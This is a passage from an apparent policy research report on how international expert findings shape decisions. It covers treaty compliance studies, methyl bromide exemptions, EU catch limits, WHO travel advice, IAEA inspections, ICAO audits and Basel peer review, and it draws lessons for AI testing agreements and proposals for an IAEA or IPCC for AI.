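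Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argued that a government may sign a treaty intending to comply, and may also later resist the temptation to impose restrictions because it signed. They added that the improvement before signing could itself be an effect of the treaty, if governments change early to be sure they can keep the promise. Von Stein had anticipated this last point, noting that restrictions became more common again about two years after signing, which is odd for a government protecting its reputation, and that long before they signed, future signatories already restricted less than countries that never did.

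The reply also found technical faults in her model:

- It depends on assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed, which nobody can check.
- One of its variables marks the years after a country has signed. That variable identifies signatories perfectly, and in such cases the method has no valid solution.
- It changed several things at once. When Simmons and Hopkins set the correlations between μ and ε to zero and left the rest of the model alone, the estimated effect in the first year was 13.7 points. With the correlations back in, their replication gave 9.8. Correcting for selection had removed only about 4 points, so most of the drop from Simmons's original estimate came from other choices, such as how to allow for time.

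The researchers instead compared similar countries. They divided the data into six-year periods and found 66 in which a country signed in the fifth year, leaving 1,634 others for comparison. Most of those were poor matches, since the average estimated chance of signing was 43% in the first group and 2% in the second. For each signing, they looked for a comparison period with a similar chance of signing and equally frequent payment restrictions over the first four years. They also checked that the paired countries were alike in openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, as rough signs of political will. They matched between 42 and 47 of the 66 signings, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than the countries they were matched with.

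| Comparison | Reduction in the chance of restrictions | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw figures | 50 points | Ignores all differences between countries |
| Simmons's model of 2000 | Up to 27 points | Ignores unmeasured differences |
| von Stein | 13 points in the first year, then almost none | Depends on assumptions that nobody can check |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 24.2 points in the year after signing (95% interval 3.9 to 43.1) | Assumes that no unmeasured difference matters |

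Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge the weakness in the last row, which is serious because the dispute was about unmeasured differences. Matching also changed which signatories they studied. In their first matched sample, the share with restrictions fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% before signing, whereas in von Stein's data it fell to 31%. Countries that had reformed early seem to have dropped out because they had no good match.

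Both results could therefore be roughly right. Signing may change little for a country that has already reformed and much more for one that hasn't. Even then, the cause of the larger change might be the IMF's entry requirement, since the IMF generally didn't let members sign while they still had restrictions. In a later review, Simmons called the available methods for dealing with selection "highly imperfect" and cited both papers.

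The same problem is worse for voluntary testing agreements, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Simmons and Hopkins started with 66 signings and still got an interval almost 40 points wide, so a statistical comparison of developers that sign with those that don't would be close to useless. Von Stein's check on timing needs fewer cases. If a developer had already tightened its safeguards in the years before it signed, the agreement probably accounts for less of the improvement.

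### Experiments with officials

Random assignment removes the selection problem because chance determines who receives a finding. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they learned the results.

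The other experiment tested whether information changed policy. The researchers told a random group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters than municipalities whose mayors hadn't heard the evidence. The main weakness is that the researchers measured adoption by asking municipal officials, who may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

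This is the clearest evidence in the section that a finding alone can change what a government does. But even though the policy was cheap, brought in money and had no obvious opponents, hearing about it did not lead most mayors to adopt it.

Officials don't always act on their own evidence either. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a team specialising in small changes to government communications, such as the wording of a letter. The cities later adopted the tested change in 27% of cases. Stronger results did not make adoption much more likely. The best predictor was whether the city already sent the message before the trial, with changes to existing messages adopted more often than new ones. A city that already posts a letter every year can keep the better wording with little effort,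 whereas somebody has to take charge of a new letter.

The trials were randomised, but the comparison between adopted and abandoned changes was not. Cities may have altered existing letters when they already cared about the problem and tried new ones only out of curiosity. The cities in the sample also chose to run trials, so they are presumably more interested in evidence than most.

The American study suggests that a developer's existing routines may affect whether it acts on an AI evaluation body's finding as much as the finding's strength does. A developer that already repairs filters before release can add one more repair, but it might not act on an equally well-supported finding that calls for a new kind of monitoring if no team exists to run it.

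Neither study tested decisions made under pressures like those on a developer deciding whether to delay a model. A mayor who sends reminder letters loses nothing to the next town, and the town keeps the extra tax. In the decision rule from the previous section, the mayor's cost D is close to zero and the share of the benefit s is close to one, whereas a developer may face a high D and a low s. The 10-point effect was measured under conditions that favour action, so it is probably too high an estimate for a costly delay.

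Another difference is that the mayors heard that a policy worked, while an AI tester often has to tell a company that its product is faulty. The company has a motive to dispute that, and its engineers may know the model better than the tester does. The mayors had no comparable reason to doubt the research on tax letters.

When a state faces a security threat, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Evidence that reminder letters work gives every mayor the same reason to send them, but evidence that a model can break into well-defended computer systems might lead one government to restrict it and another to buy it for its intelligence service. Unlike the mayors and cities in the experiments, a government may also face a rival whose testers it suspects of exaggerating or hiding a result, and secrecy can prevent it from checking.

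## Records that compare expert advice with the decision that followed

The mayors and cities in those experiments gave up little by acting on the evidence. Pesticide bans and cuts to fishing catches impose much larger losses on growers and fishing fleets, and governments often consult a technical body before deciding on them. If that body recommends something specific, such as a catch limit in tonnes, researchers can count how often decisions match the advice or measure how far they differ from it.

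The share of decisions that follow expert advice can give a very different impression from the size of the departures. Suppose scientists advise a catch of 100 tonnes for each of ten fish stocks. If ministers allow 102 tonnes for nine stocks and 100 for the tenth, they follow the advice only 10% of the time but exceed the advised total by 1.8%. If they allow 100 tonnes for nine stocks and 300 for the tenth, they follow the advice 90% of the time but exceed the total by 20%.

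Formal procedures usually ensure that decision-makers receive the advice before they decide, so the hard part is working out what they would have decided without it.

### Methyl bromide exemptions

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills pests in soil and stored food, but it also damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on such chemicals, industrialised countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for "critical" uses with no workable alternative. When a country requests an exemption, a group of experts called the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee recommends an amount, and the treaty's members, known as the parties, decide. The ban applies unless the parties agree to an exemption. When they failed to agree on exemptions in 2003, they had to call an extraordinary meeting for March 2004.

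TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the committee and its parent panel, lists the amounts requested and approved. Requests from industrialised countries fell from 18,704 tonnes for 2005 to 2.85 tonnes for 2025. The parties approved between 80% and 96% of the total requested for each year from 2005 to 2013, and almost all of it for 2014 to 2016. But these are approvals as a share of requests, so they don't show how often the parties followed the committee's recommendations.

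American growers seeking exemptions to use methyl bromide in 2008 first applied to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which checked whether they had alternatives. According to EPA's *2008 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, the government sent the national request to the treaty's secretariat on 24 January 2006. The request covered 15 crops or uses and came to 25% of the country's 1991 level, though EPA's later summary, *Critical Use Exemption Information*, gives the figure as 23%.

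The committee recommended a substantial cut. When the parties met in New Delhi that autumn, the United States objected that the committee had replaced countries' judgement with its own and had ignored the circumstances of each request. Australia, New Zealand and Israel also challenged particular recommendations, while Chile wanted the parties to adopt the figures unchanged. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 October* (2006) records that the parties also disagreed about whether they were entitled to question the figures.

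The parties to the Montreal Protocol approved 5,356 tonnes of methyl bromide for the United States, including 1,406 for tomatoes and 1,350 for strawberry fields, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/13*. That was 1,059 tonnes less than the United States had requested. Beyond Pesticides' *Montreal Protocol Nations Grant U.S. Methyl Bromide Uses Despite Ban* (2006) reported that the committee advising the parties had recommended a larger cut, so the parties approved more than the committee advised.

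| Step | Date | Tonnes | Share of 1991 level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States makes its request | January 2006 | 6,415 | 25% |
| Committee recommends an amount | 2006 | Less than the parties approved | Below 21% |
| Parties approve critical uses | November 2006 | 5,356 | 21% |
| Parties cap new production and imports | November 2006 | 4,595 | 18% |
| EPA authorises critical uses at home | December 2007 | 4,813.5 | 19% |
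| EPA allows new production and imports | December 2007 | Just over 3,000 | 12% |

The cap on new production meant that 761 of the approved tonnes had to come from existing stocks. The EPA then authorised 542 tonnes less than the parties had approved for 2008, according to PCT's *EPA authorizes critical uses of methyl bromide for 2008*. For 2009, the parties approved 4,262 tonnes and the EPA allowed 4,195, of which 2,276 were new production and imports and 1,919 came from stocks, according to the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009).

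The United States asked for considerably more than it later allocated. It may have expected a cut and asked for extra, or growers' needs may have fallen during the nearly two years between the request and the domestic rule. In either case, the request is a poor estimate of how much methyl bromide Americans would have used without the committee, so the 1,059-tonne cut probably overstates the effect of international review.

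### Catch limits

In fisheries, researchers have compared advice with decisions over a longer period and for many more cases. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) recommends maximum catches for fish stocks, and EU fisheries ministers then set limits, usually once a year. *Landing the blame* found that the limits averaged 20% above the advice from 2001 to 2015. *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas*, which covers 2001 to 2019, found that ministers set six in ten limits above the advice and that the average excess fell from 39% to 10% over that period.

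Denmark and the United Kingdom gained the most extra tonnes, while Spain and Portugal gained the most in percentage terms. This could reflect bargaining power, since ministers negotiate the limits with one another. But if every country received the same small percentage increase, those with large quotas would still gain many tonnes, so tonnage alone doesn't show who bargained hardest.

EU law required all stocks to be fished sustainably by 2020. ClientEarth, an environmental law group that campaigns for stricter catch limits, found that ministers missed this deadline. In *Taking stock 2024* (2024), the group judged that the 2024 limits were better overall than those of the previous four years, but that progress since 2015 was still far too slow. The legal duty may have helped to narrow the gap between expert advice and catch limits, but a gap remained.

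How an analyst measures the gap also affects which decisions look worst. ClientEarth's *Taking stock 2021* (2021) compared stocks that only the EU manages with those it shares with the UK. Limits above the advice made up a larger share of the tonnage for shared stocks, but the average difference between a limit and the advice was mostly bigger for EU-only stocks. A more basic difficulty is that the areas catch limits cover rarely match the stocks ICES assesses, so analysts have to decide how to divide the advice between areas. UK government officials warned in *Assessing the sustainability of fishing catch limits for 2026* that this makes the comparison complex and open to interpretation.

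Some departures from expert advice involve countries outside the EU as well as EU ministers. In September 2025 ICES advised cutting the catch of north-east Atlantic mackerel by 70%, from 576,968 tonnes to 174,357. Saving Seafood (2025) reported that when the states that fish in the region met in November, some opposed a limit in line with that advice. Mackerel move between national waters, so a country that accepts a cut can't be sure its own fleet will later catch the fish it spares.

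### Travel advice and medicines

On 8 August 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa an international emergency. Its emergency committee recommended that affected countries screen departing travellers and that other countries not impose general bans on travel or trade, according to *Travel and Border Health Measures to Prevent the International Spread of Ebola*.

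Many governments restricted travel during the Ebola outbreak despite WHO advice not to. Of 187 states with usable data, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread transmission, and another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, such as quarantine or a medical certificate, for a combined 31%. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2019) put the share that set up trade or travel barriers against WHO advice at close to 25%, both in this outbreak and in the 2009 influenza pandemic. The two Ebola figures probably differ because they cover different measures.

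The International Health Regulations, a binding treaty, allow a state to go beyond WHO's recommendations if it has a public health reason or scientific evidence. Tejpar and Hoffman argue in *Canada's Violation of International Law during the 2014–16 Ebola Outbreak* that Canada's visa restrictions met neither condition and were therefore illegal. But WHO had no power to penalize Canada, which faced little beyond criticism.

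A government that ignored the advice may still have been acting in its own country's interest. Otsuki and Nishiura (2016) modelled the 2014 restrictions in *Reduced Risk of Importing Ebola Virus Disease because of Travel Restrictions* and concluded that the restrictions lowered the risk of importing the disease. WHO raised wider concerns during a later outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, warning that closing borders pushes travellers towards unmonitored crossings, hampers the response and can damage local economies. Much of this harm falls on others, while the country that closes its border gets whatever protection the closure brings.

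About 69% of states complied in 2014, but WHO did not necessarily persuade them, since a state that had never considered a travel ban complied by doing nothing. Worsnop argues that declaring an emergency may lead to more barriers, because it alarms some governments and WHO does nothing to penalize those that impose them. If so, WHO pushed those governments toward the measures it advised against. In January 2020 WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 and again recommended no travel restrictions. Most governments had imposed some within a few months, which suggests that compliance in 2014 depended heavily on how distant the threat seemed.

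Medicines appear to be at the other extreme. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the quality, safety and efficacy of many new medicines, and the European Commission uses that assessment to approve or refuse them (*Our Involvement in the CHMP*, from the German regulator Paul-Ehrlich-Institut). The Commission's decision is legally binding and usually comes within 67 days (*European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*, Pink Sheet).

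The Commission doesn't always accept the EMA's opinion. When the EMA advised against renewing the conditional approval of Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the Commission sent the opinion back for review. Experts from member states had raised scientific questions, and a court had recently ruled on impartiality in drug approvals. Citeline's *European Commission Dangles Conditional Approval Reprieve For PTC Therapeutics' Translarna* calls this "a very rare move". In another case, the Commission refused to approve a French company's drug for a rare disease, against the advice of both the EMA's committee and a committee of member states. Citeline's *European Commission defends non-approval of orphan drug amid claims of "favouritism"* reports that the Commission then had to defend itself against claims of favouritism.

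These cases suggest that departures are unusual, but they don't provide a rate. Counting only final decisions could also miss some disagreements, because an opinion that the Commission sends back may change before the Commission decides.

| Record | Who decides | If nobody acts | Cost of departing from the advice | How often deciders followed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methyl bromide exemptions | Parties to the Montreal Protocol, by consensus | The ban applies | A dispute among parties whose consent the applicant needs | No overall rate; the parties exceeded the advice on the American request for 2008 |
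| Catch limits | EU ministers, who negotiate with other states over shared stocks | Shared stocks have no common limit, and fishing can continue | Fewer fish later, and possible failure to meet EU law | In about four in ten cases, 2001–2019, counting limits at or below the advice |
| Travel advice on Ebola | Each state | Travel continues, as WHO advised | A duty to justify the measure and inform WHO, with no penalty | 69% of 187 states in the 2014 outbreak |
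| Medicines | European Commission | A new medicine stays unapproved | Public criticism and possible legal challenges | No rate; Citeline called one departure "very rare" |

The rates in the last column don't rank the advisers by influence, because some advice is harder to follow. In the Ebola record, doing nothing counts as following the advice. To reduce fishing from the previous year's level, ministers have to agree on a lower limit, and their own fleets bear the immediate loss.

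### When advisers anticipate the answer

Even when every decision matches the advice, the advisers may only be recommending what the deciders will accept. An adviser that expects the deciders to reject a strict recommendation may soften it to keep some influence, or because they control its mandate. Downs and his colleagues raised the same doubt about high compliance with treaties.

The decision on Canada's methyl bromide request for 2025 matched the expert advice, but the match is little evidence of the advice's influence. Canada asked for 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery, and the committee's interim recommendation was the full amount. The parties then approved that amount, according to UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. But Canada had already reduced its request to 26% below the previous year's approval and planned to stop asking by 2026. The committee may have encouraged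 that plan in earlier years, but the match alone doesn't show that it did.

The treaty's rules also let the parties shape the committee's advice in advance. The parties must approve the committee's standard assumptions, and for a continuing use the committee takes the amount they last approved as its baseline. If it recommends a cut, the country can send more evidence under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's published procedures. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2004) reported that the parties also set up a group to review the committee's procedures and terms of reference as part of their 2004 compromise on exemptions. These arrangements can correct mistakes, such as a recommendation that overlooks local soil conditions, but they also give a country that dislikes strict advice several chances to weaken it.

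Researchers could compare the committee's interim recommendations with its final ones to tell whether it was correcting itself or giving way to pressure. It was probably correcting itself if the recommended amounts rose mainly when countries supplied new technical evidence, and probably giving way if they rose for powerful countries without such evidence. Methyl bromide is the best case for this test because the committee publishes interim reports and the EPA placed its answers to the committee's questions for 2009 in a public docket. Researchers would need those documents because the historical tables of requests and approvals aren't enough on their own.

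Some advisers keep giving unwelcome advice. The methyl bromide committee recommended a larger cut in 2006 than the United States or the parties collectively would accept. WHO continued to oppose travel restrictions after many states had ignored its advice in 2014. The mackerel advice was also unwelcome. These examples are evidence against the idea that advisers always soften their recommendations, although a body that recommends a 70% cut might privately have preferred a larger one.

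Advice is harder to soften when it follows from a rule. ICES (2025) chose its mackerel figure to give a 50% chance that the spawning stock would be above a danger level in 2027. Governments that wanted a larger catch would have to change the rule or the estimate of the stock. Both can change to some extent, since the cut partly reflected a revised estimate of how many mackerel there were. Governments can also ask for additional figures. ICES's *Latest advice* lists EU requests for further work on stocks for which ICES had advised little or no fishing, including catch scenarios for one stock of sole. Such work can give ministers a less restrictive figure to cite, even if the original recommendation stays the same.

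The gap in EU fisheries could also have narrowed because ministers lowered their limits or because ICES raised its recommendations. Fishing pressure helps to distinguish these explanations. In the north-east Atlantic and nearby EU waters, the median rate of fishing was 51% above the sustainable level in 2003, but by 2024 the average was within it. Higher recommendations alone would not explain that decline, so lower limits probably account for at least part of the narrowing. This evidence isn't fully independent of the advice, because estimates of fishing pressure and recommended catches both rely on scientific assessments of the same stocks.

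The EMA's draft opinions could help show whether the agency adjusted its advice to suit the Commission, as could any record of what Commission officials said before the agency's committee voted. The public disputes mostly concern a different kind of bias. Investigate Europe reported that the agency had to re-evaluate PharmaMar's drug Aplidin after allegations of a conflict of interest. Such a conflict could distort an opinion, but it wouldn't show that the agency had adjusted its advice for the Commission.

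Even complete drafts wouldn't show what decision-makers would have done without advice. The New Delhi meeting came close to a decision made without advice. Russia had asked to use CFC-113, an ozone-depleting solvent, in its aerospace industry from 2007 to 2010, but had applied too late for a full technical review. The parties allowed 150 tonnes for 2007 and left the later years for review. They might have been this cautious on their own, but the treaty's technical panel had already suggested a one-year exemption.

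## Case histories of international inspection, peer review and scientific assessment

Case histories can often show the order of events, which a count of how often decision-makers follow advice leaves out. Four international bodies have records long enough for such histories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how countries oversee air safety. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision reviews bank rules, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research.

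### Nuclear inspections

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Iraq had agreed to this, and before 1991 inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. They missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at a site they visited. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider access.

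In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-country Board of Governors approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it gives inspectors more information, lets them into places it hasn't declared as nuclear sites, and allows them to take environmental samples. The change was a response to North Korea as well as Iraq. In 1992 the agency had found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match the samples, and North Korea then refused a special inspection. The protocol applies only to countries that accept it. Iran signed in 2003, stopped applying it in 2006, and applied it again from 2016 to 2021.

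Inspectors had better access when they returned to Iraq in November 2002, but their work did not prevent war. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The American-led invasion began within two weeks. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991, confirming the inspectors' finding.

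The US government also accused Iraq of hiding chemical and biological weapons, which a separate UN team was looking for, so it might have invaded even if it had fully believed ElBaradei. The inspections may have had more effect on other members of the UN Security Council, which never authorised the invasion. France, Germany and Russia cited the inspectors' progress in arguing for more time, though they may have opposed the war anyway.

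In Iran's case, governments did act on the agency's findings. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it didn't, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A 2015 deal suspended those sanctions until 2025. It is hard to say how much the agency's findings contributed to the deal, because the United States and the EU had added harsher sanctions on Iranian oil and banks.

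On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its inspection agreement (Murphy 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

Israel must have planned its attack before the vote, because an air campaign on that scale takes much longer to prepare than the day between them. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), also supported the talks then under way between the United States and Iran, and left the report to the Security Council for later. It found Iran in breach for failing since 2019 to explain uranium traces and other signs of undeclared work, which the agency linked to a programme that ended in the early 2000s. It also raised a more current concern, Iran's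 rapid accumulation of highly enriched uranium. Israel may have chosen its date with the vote in mind, or found the attack easier to defend afterwards, but the sequence alone does not establish either.

Iran International reported that Iran called the finding political and ordered a new enrichment site. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but cancelled the agreement when the IAEA Board passed another critical resolution in November 2025, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

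The IAEA's board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, according to ABP Live's opinion article *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It voted to do so on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China, which can veto any sanctions, voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in the Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

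The agency now knows less about Iran's uranium than it did before the 2025 finding. It estimates that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). How much survived is unclear. In November 2026 the agency reported that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities, and that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran told the agency that inspections couldn't resume until the American military threat ended (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). The strikes probably account for most of the lost access. But the agreement remained in place through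 the aftermath of the strikes until Iran cancelled it in November 2025 because of a resolution, which suggests that a country can respond to an unwelcome finding by shutting inspectors out.

### Air safety audits

ICAO, a UN agency, sets safety standards for aviation and since 1999 has audited whether national regulators can enforce them. Its auditors examine a country's laws, inspectors and licensing, and leave the regulator to check individual airlines. If a regulator lets airlines fly without meeting the minimum standards, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern", but it can't ground an aircraft.

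The United States and the EU can refuse airlines access to their airports. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign regulators against ICAO's standards since 1992. When it puts a country in Category 2, that country's airlines can't add flights to the United States. Since 2006 the EU has published a list of airlines it bans or restricts, and ICAO's findings are part of the evidence it considers. Some bans cover every airline a country's regulator has licensed.

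ICAO audited Thailand's aviation regulator in January 2015 and found serious faults in how it licensed airlines. Japan and South Korea responded that spring by stopping Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published a safety concern in June, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December. The Thai government set up a new regulator, which examined the airlines again. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand to Category 1 until 2025.

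The audit preceded both the restrictions and the reforms, which suggests that ICAO influenced them. But the FAA sends its own assessors, so it might have downgraded Thailand without the audit. Foreign regulators also don't simply copy ICAO. The EU considered Thailand's case in December 2015 and banned none of its airlines.

ICAO relies on others to penalize countries, much as the Financial Action Task Force relies on banks. Flight restrictions are public and dated, whereas the banks' response has to be inferred from market data. The effect of a restriction depends on how much the country stands to lose. Thailand depends partly on tourism and had airlines that wanted to expand abroad. A country whose airlines fly only domestic routes would lose little from an American or European ban and might leave the same faults uncorrected.

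### Peer review of bank rules

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, made up of central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum capital levels, but these have no force until each member writes them into its own rules. Before 2012, the Committee left this step to its members and had never put them through peer review, according to ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50*.

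A review now takes about a year. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The member assesses its own rules.
2. Experts from other members compare those rules with the Basel text line by line, with two assessors on each part.
3. The team sends the member a list of possible deviations. It uses data from banks that normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets to estimate how much each deviation changes their reported capital.
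4. The member can correct its rules until a cut-off date, roughly three months before publication. Only final, binding rules count.
5. A separate team checks the draft, and the Committee approves and publishes the report with a grade.

Strict rules in one area earn no credit against lax rules in another. The assessors don't check whether banks obey the rules.

The cut-off date gives officials a reason to act quickly, since deviations corrected by then don't lower the grade. By December 2016 the Committee had reviewed the capital rules of all its members and identified more than 1,000 deviations. The Basel Committee (2016) reported that members corrected "the large majority" during the reviews. During China's review, the regulator issued four new documents to remove deviations and received the top grade (Basel Committee, 2013).

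Of the four bodies, the Basel Committee offers the best evidence that findings changed decisions, because officials corrected specific provisions within months of learning about the flaws in them. The evidence is weaker on how much the changes mattered. Members knew their reviews were coming and may have held back corrections they already planned. Many deviations, such as unclear wording, were probably easy to fix, and a corrected rule doesn't by itself make a bank safer. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, an article on the later follow-up, counted 98 flaws, including 32 "material findings", and reported that members had addressed most of them. The authorities under review supplied the information for such follow-ups, according to the Basel Committee (2017).

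Some large departures from the Basel standards remained after the reviews. In December 2014 a team under a Canadian official rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" overall (Basel Committee, *Assessment of Basel III regulations*, 2014). Of the rules' 14 parts, 8 were compliant, 4 were largely compliant, and the other 2 received the two lowest grades. The EU exempted some derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) from a capital charge for the risk that the other party's credit worsens. It also let banks hold less capital against loans to small businesses.

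The European Commission replied that legislators had deliberately introduced the small-business discount to protect lending and growth (Mondo Visione republished the reply). On derivatives, it argued that new legislation was hard to justify while the Committee was rewriting its own standard. The reviewers had therefore told the EU little that it didn't already know. Procedure also mattered, because China's regulator could issue new documents itself, while the EU had to pass legislation. Two parts of the American rules, securitisation and market risk, received the second-lowest grade, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

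Members have been even slower to adopt the final reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which they had agreed to apply from January 2023. By May 2025 about 70% had done so or soon would, but the United States and Britain hadn't, according to A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026). An American proposal in 2023 would have raised capital requirements significantly. It failed because of opposition from Congress, banks and governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026).

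Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that American regulators tried again in March 2026, with a proposal that had no deadline. According to Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, the United States also rejected the "output floor", which left the EU with difficult choices. The floor limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models. If the standard formulas give 100 and the bank's models give 60, the bank must use at least 72.5.

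The European Commission then moved to delay new rules on trading risk until the end of 2029, so that European banks wouldn't be at a disadvantage to American and British ones (24 Chasa's *ЕС отлага с три години новите капиталови изисквания за пазарен риск*). In the decision rule from the theory section, a rival's refusal had raised D, the EU's cost of compliance.

Peer reviewers haven't yet assessed these latest departures. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025) lists no review of American or EU capital rules since December 2014. Banks have tried to influence how the next review will work. Writing for the American Bankers Association, Carney (2025) asked that reviews judge "substance over form" and give credit for the strength of the American framework. The handbook published six months later includes the first principle but still gives no credit for stricter rules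 elsewhere. The timing doesn't prove that lobbying worked, since the Committee may already have followed that principle.

### Climate assessments

The IPCC, founded in 1988, assesses published research and does not carry out inspections. Its authors write long reports, then meet with government delegates, who approve a short summary line by line. Delegates can propose changes, but the authors have to confirm that the wording agrees with the underlying chapters. Because governments have approved each sentence, they can't easily dismiss it later as someone else's opinion.

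The drawback of having governments approve the IPCC's summary is that they can remove text they dislike. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut about three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. The full chapter kept the material, but ministers are less likely to read the chapter than the summary.

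A change in British climate law can be traced clearly to an IPCC report. The IPCC concluded in October 2018 that keeping global warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. A week later, British ministers cited the report when they asked their official climate advisers whether to tighten the national target. In May 2019, the advisers recommended net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and Parliament put that target into law in June.

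However, the minister responsible, Claire Perry, had announced in April 2018 that she would ask for this advice once the report was out, so the government was considering a tighter target before it saw the finding. The report probably helped shape the date and level of the new target, as did cheaper renewable power, large climate protests and a prime minister about to leave office.

Elsewhere, agreement on the science has had less effect on policy. Two months after governments approved the 2018 summary, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report. At the 2023 conference in Dubai, governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030. The UN Environment Programme estimated 2023 emissions at 57.1 billion tonnes, a record at the time.

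Those figures show that governments can accept a finding and still not act on it. A country pays for its own emission cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, so its s in the decision rule is small however firmly it believes the report. The IPCC may still have had an effect, because emissions might have risen faster without it.

### Visibility, action and the cost of refusal

| Body | What it could see | Who acted on its findings | What refusal cost |
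| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | Declared material; more where a country accepted the Additional Protocol | The Board, then the Security Council if no permanent member used its veto | Sanctions on Iran after 2006; no new Council action by November 2026 |
| ICAO | National regulators' laws, staff and licensing | The country itself; the FAA, the EU and other foreign regulators | Lost flights abroad, for countries whose airlines wanted them |
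| Basel Committee | The text of members' rules, and bank data to measure deviations | National regulators and legislators | A poor published grade |
| IPCC | Published research | Governments, each for itself | Criticism |

Access alone doesn't explain a body's influence. Inspectors in Iraq saw far more in 2003 than before 1991 and still couldn't stop the war, while Basel reviewers, who mostly read rules, obtained hundreds of corrections. Many of these corrections happened because they were easy to make. Where action was difficult, the clearest case of change is Thailand, whose airlines faced a loss that the government couldn't avoid by disputing the audit.

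An inspecting body can also lose access when the party it inspects refuses to cooperate. Inspectors left Iran even though it was legally required to admit them. A developer that resented a finding from AISI could legally withhold its next model from the institute.

### An IAEA or an IPCC for AI

OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would eventually need something like the IAEA. Others have called for an IPCC for AI. Critics object that AI has no material as traceable as uranium, and that private companies develop it and release new models quickly.

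The objection that AI has nothing closely equivalent to nuclear material is strong. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon. Iran's 440.9 kg, enriched to 60%, contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, so the agency counts it as enough for ten. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI model, which is a set of files that a thief can copy without removing the original. The closest substitute is the advanced chips that developers use to train models. Few companies make them, and large data centres are hard to hide. But counting chips doesn't show what a model can do, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors would also face the problem they had in Iraq before 1991, when they checked what the country declared and missed its undeclared nuclear activities.

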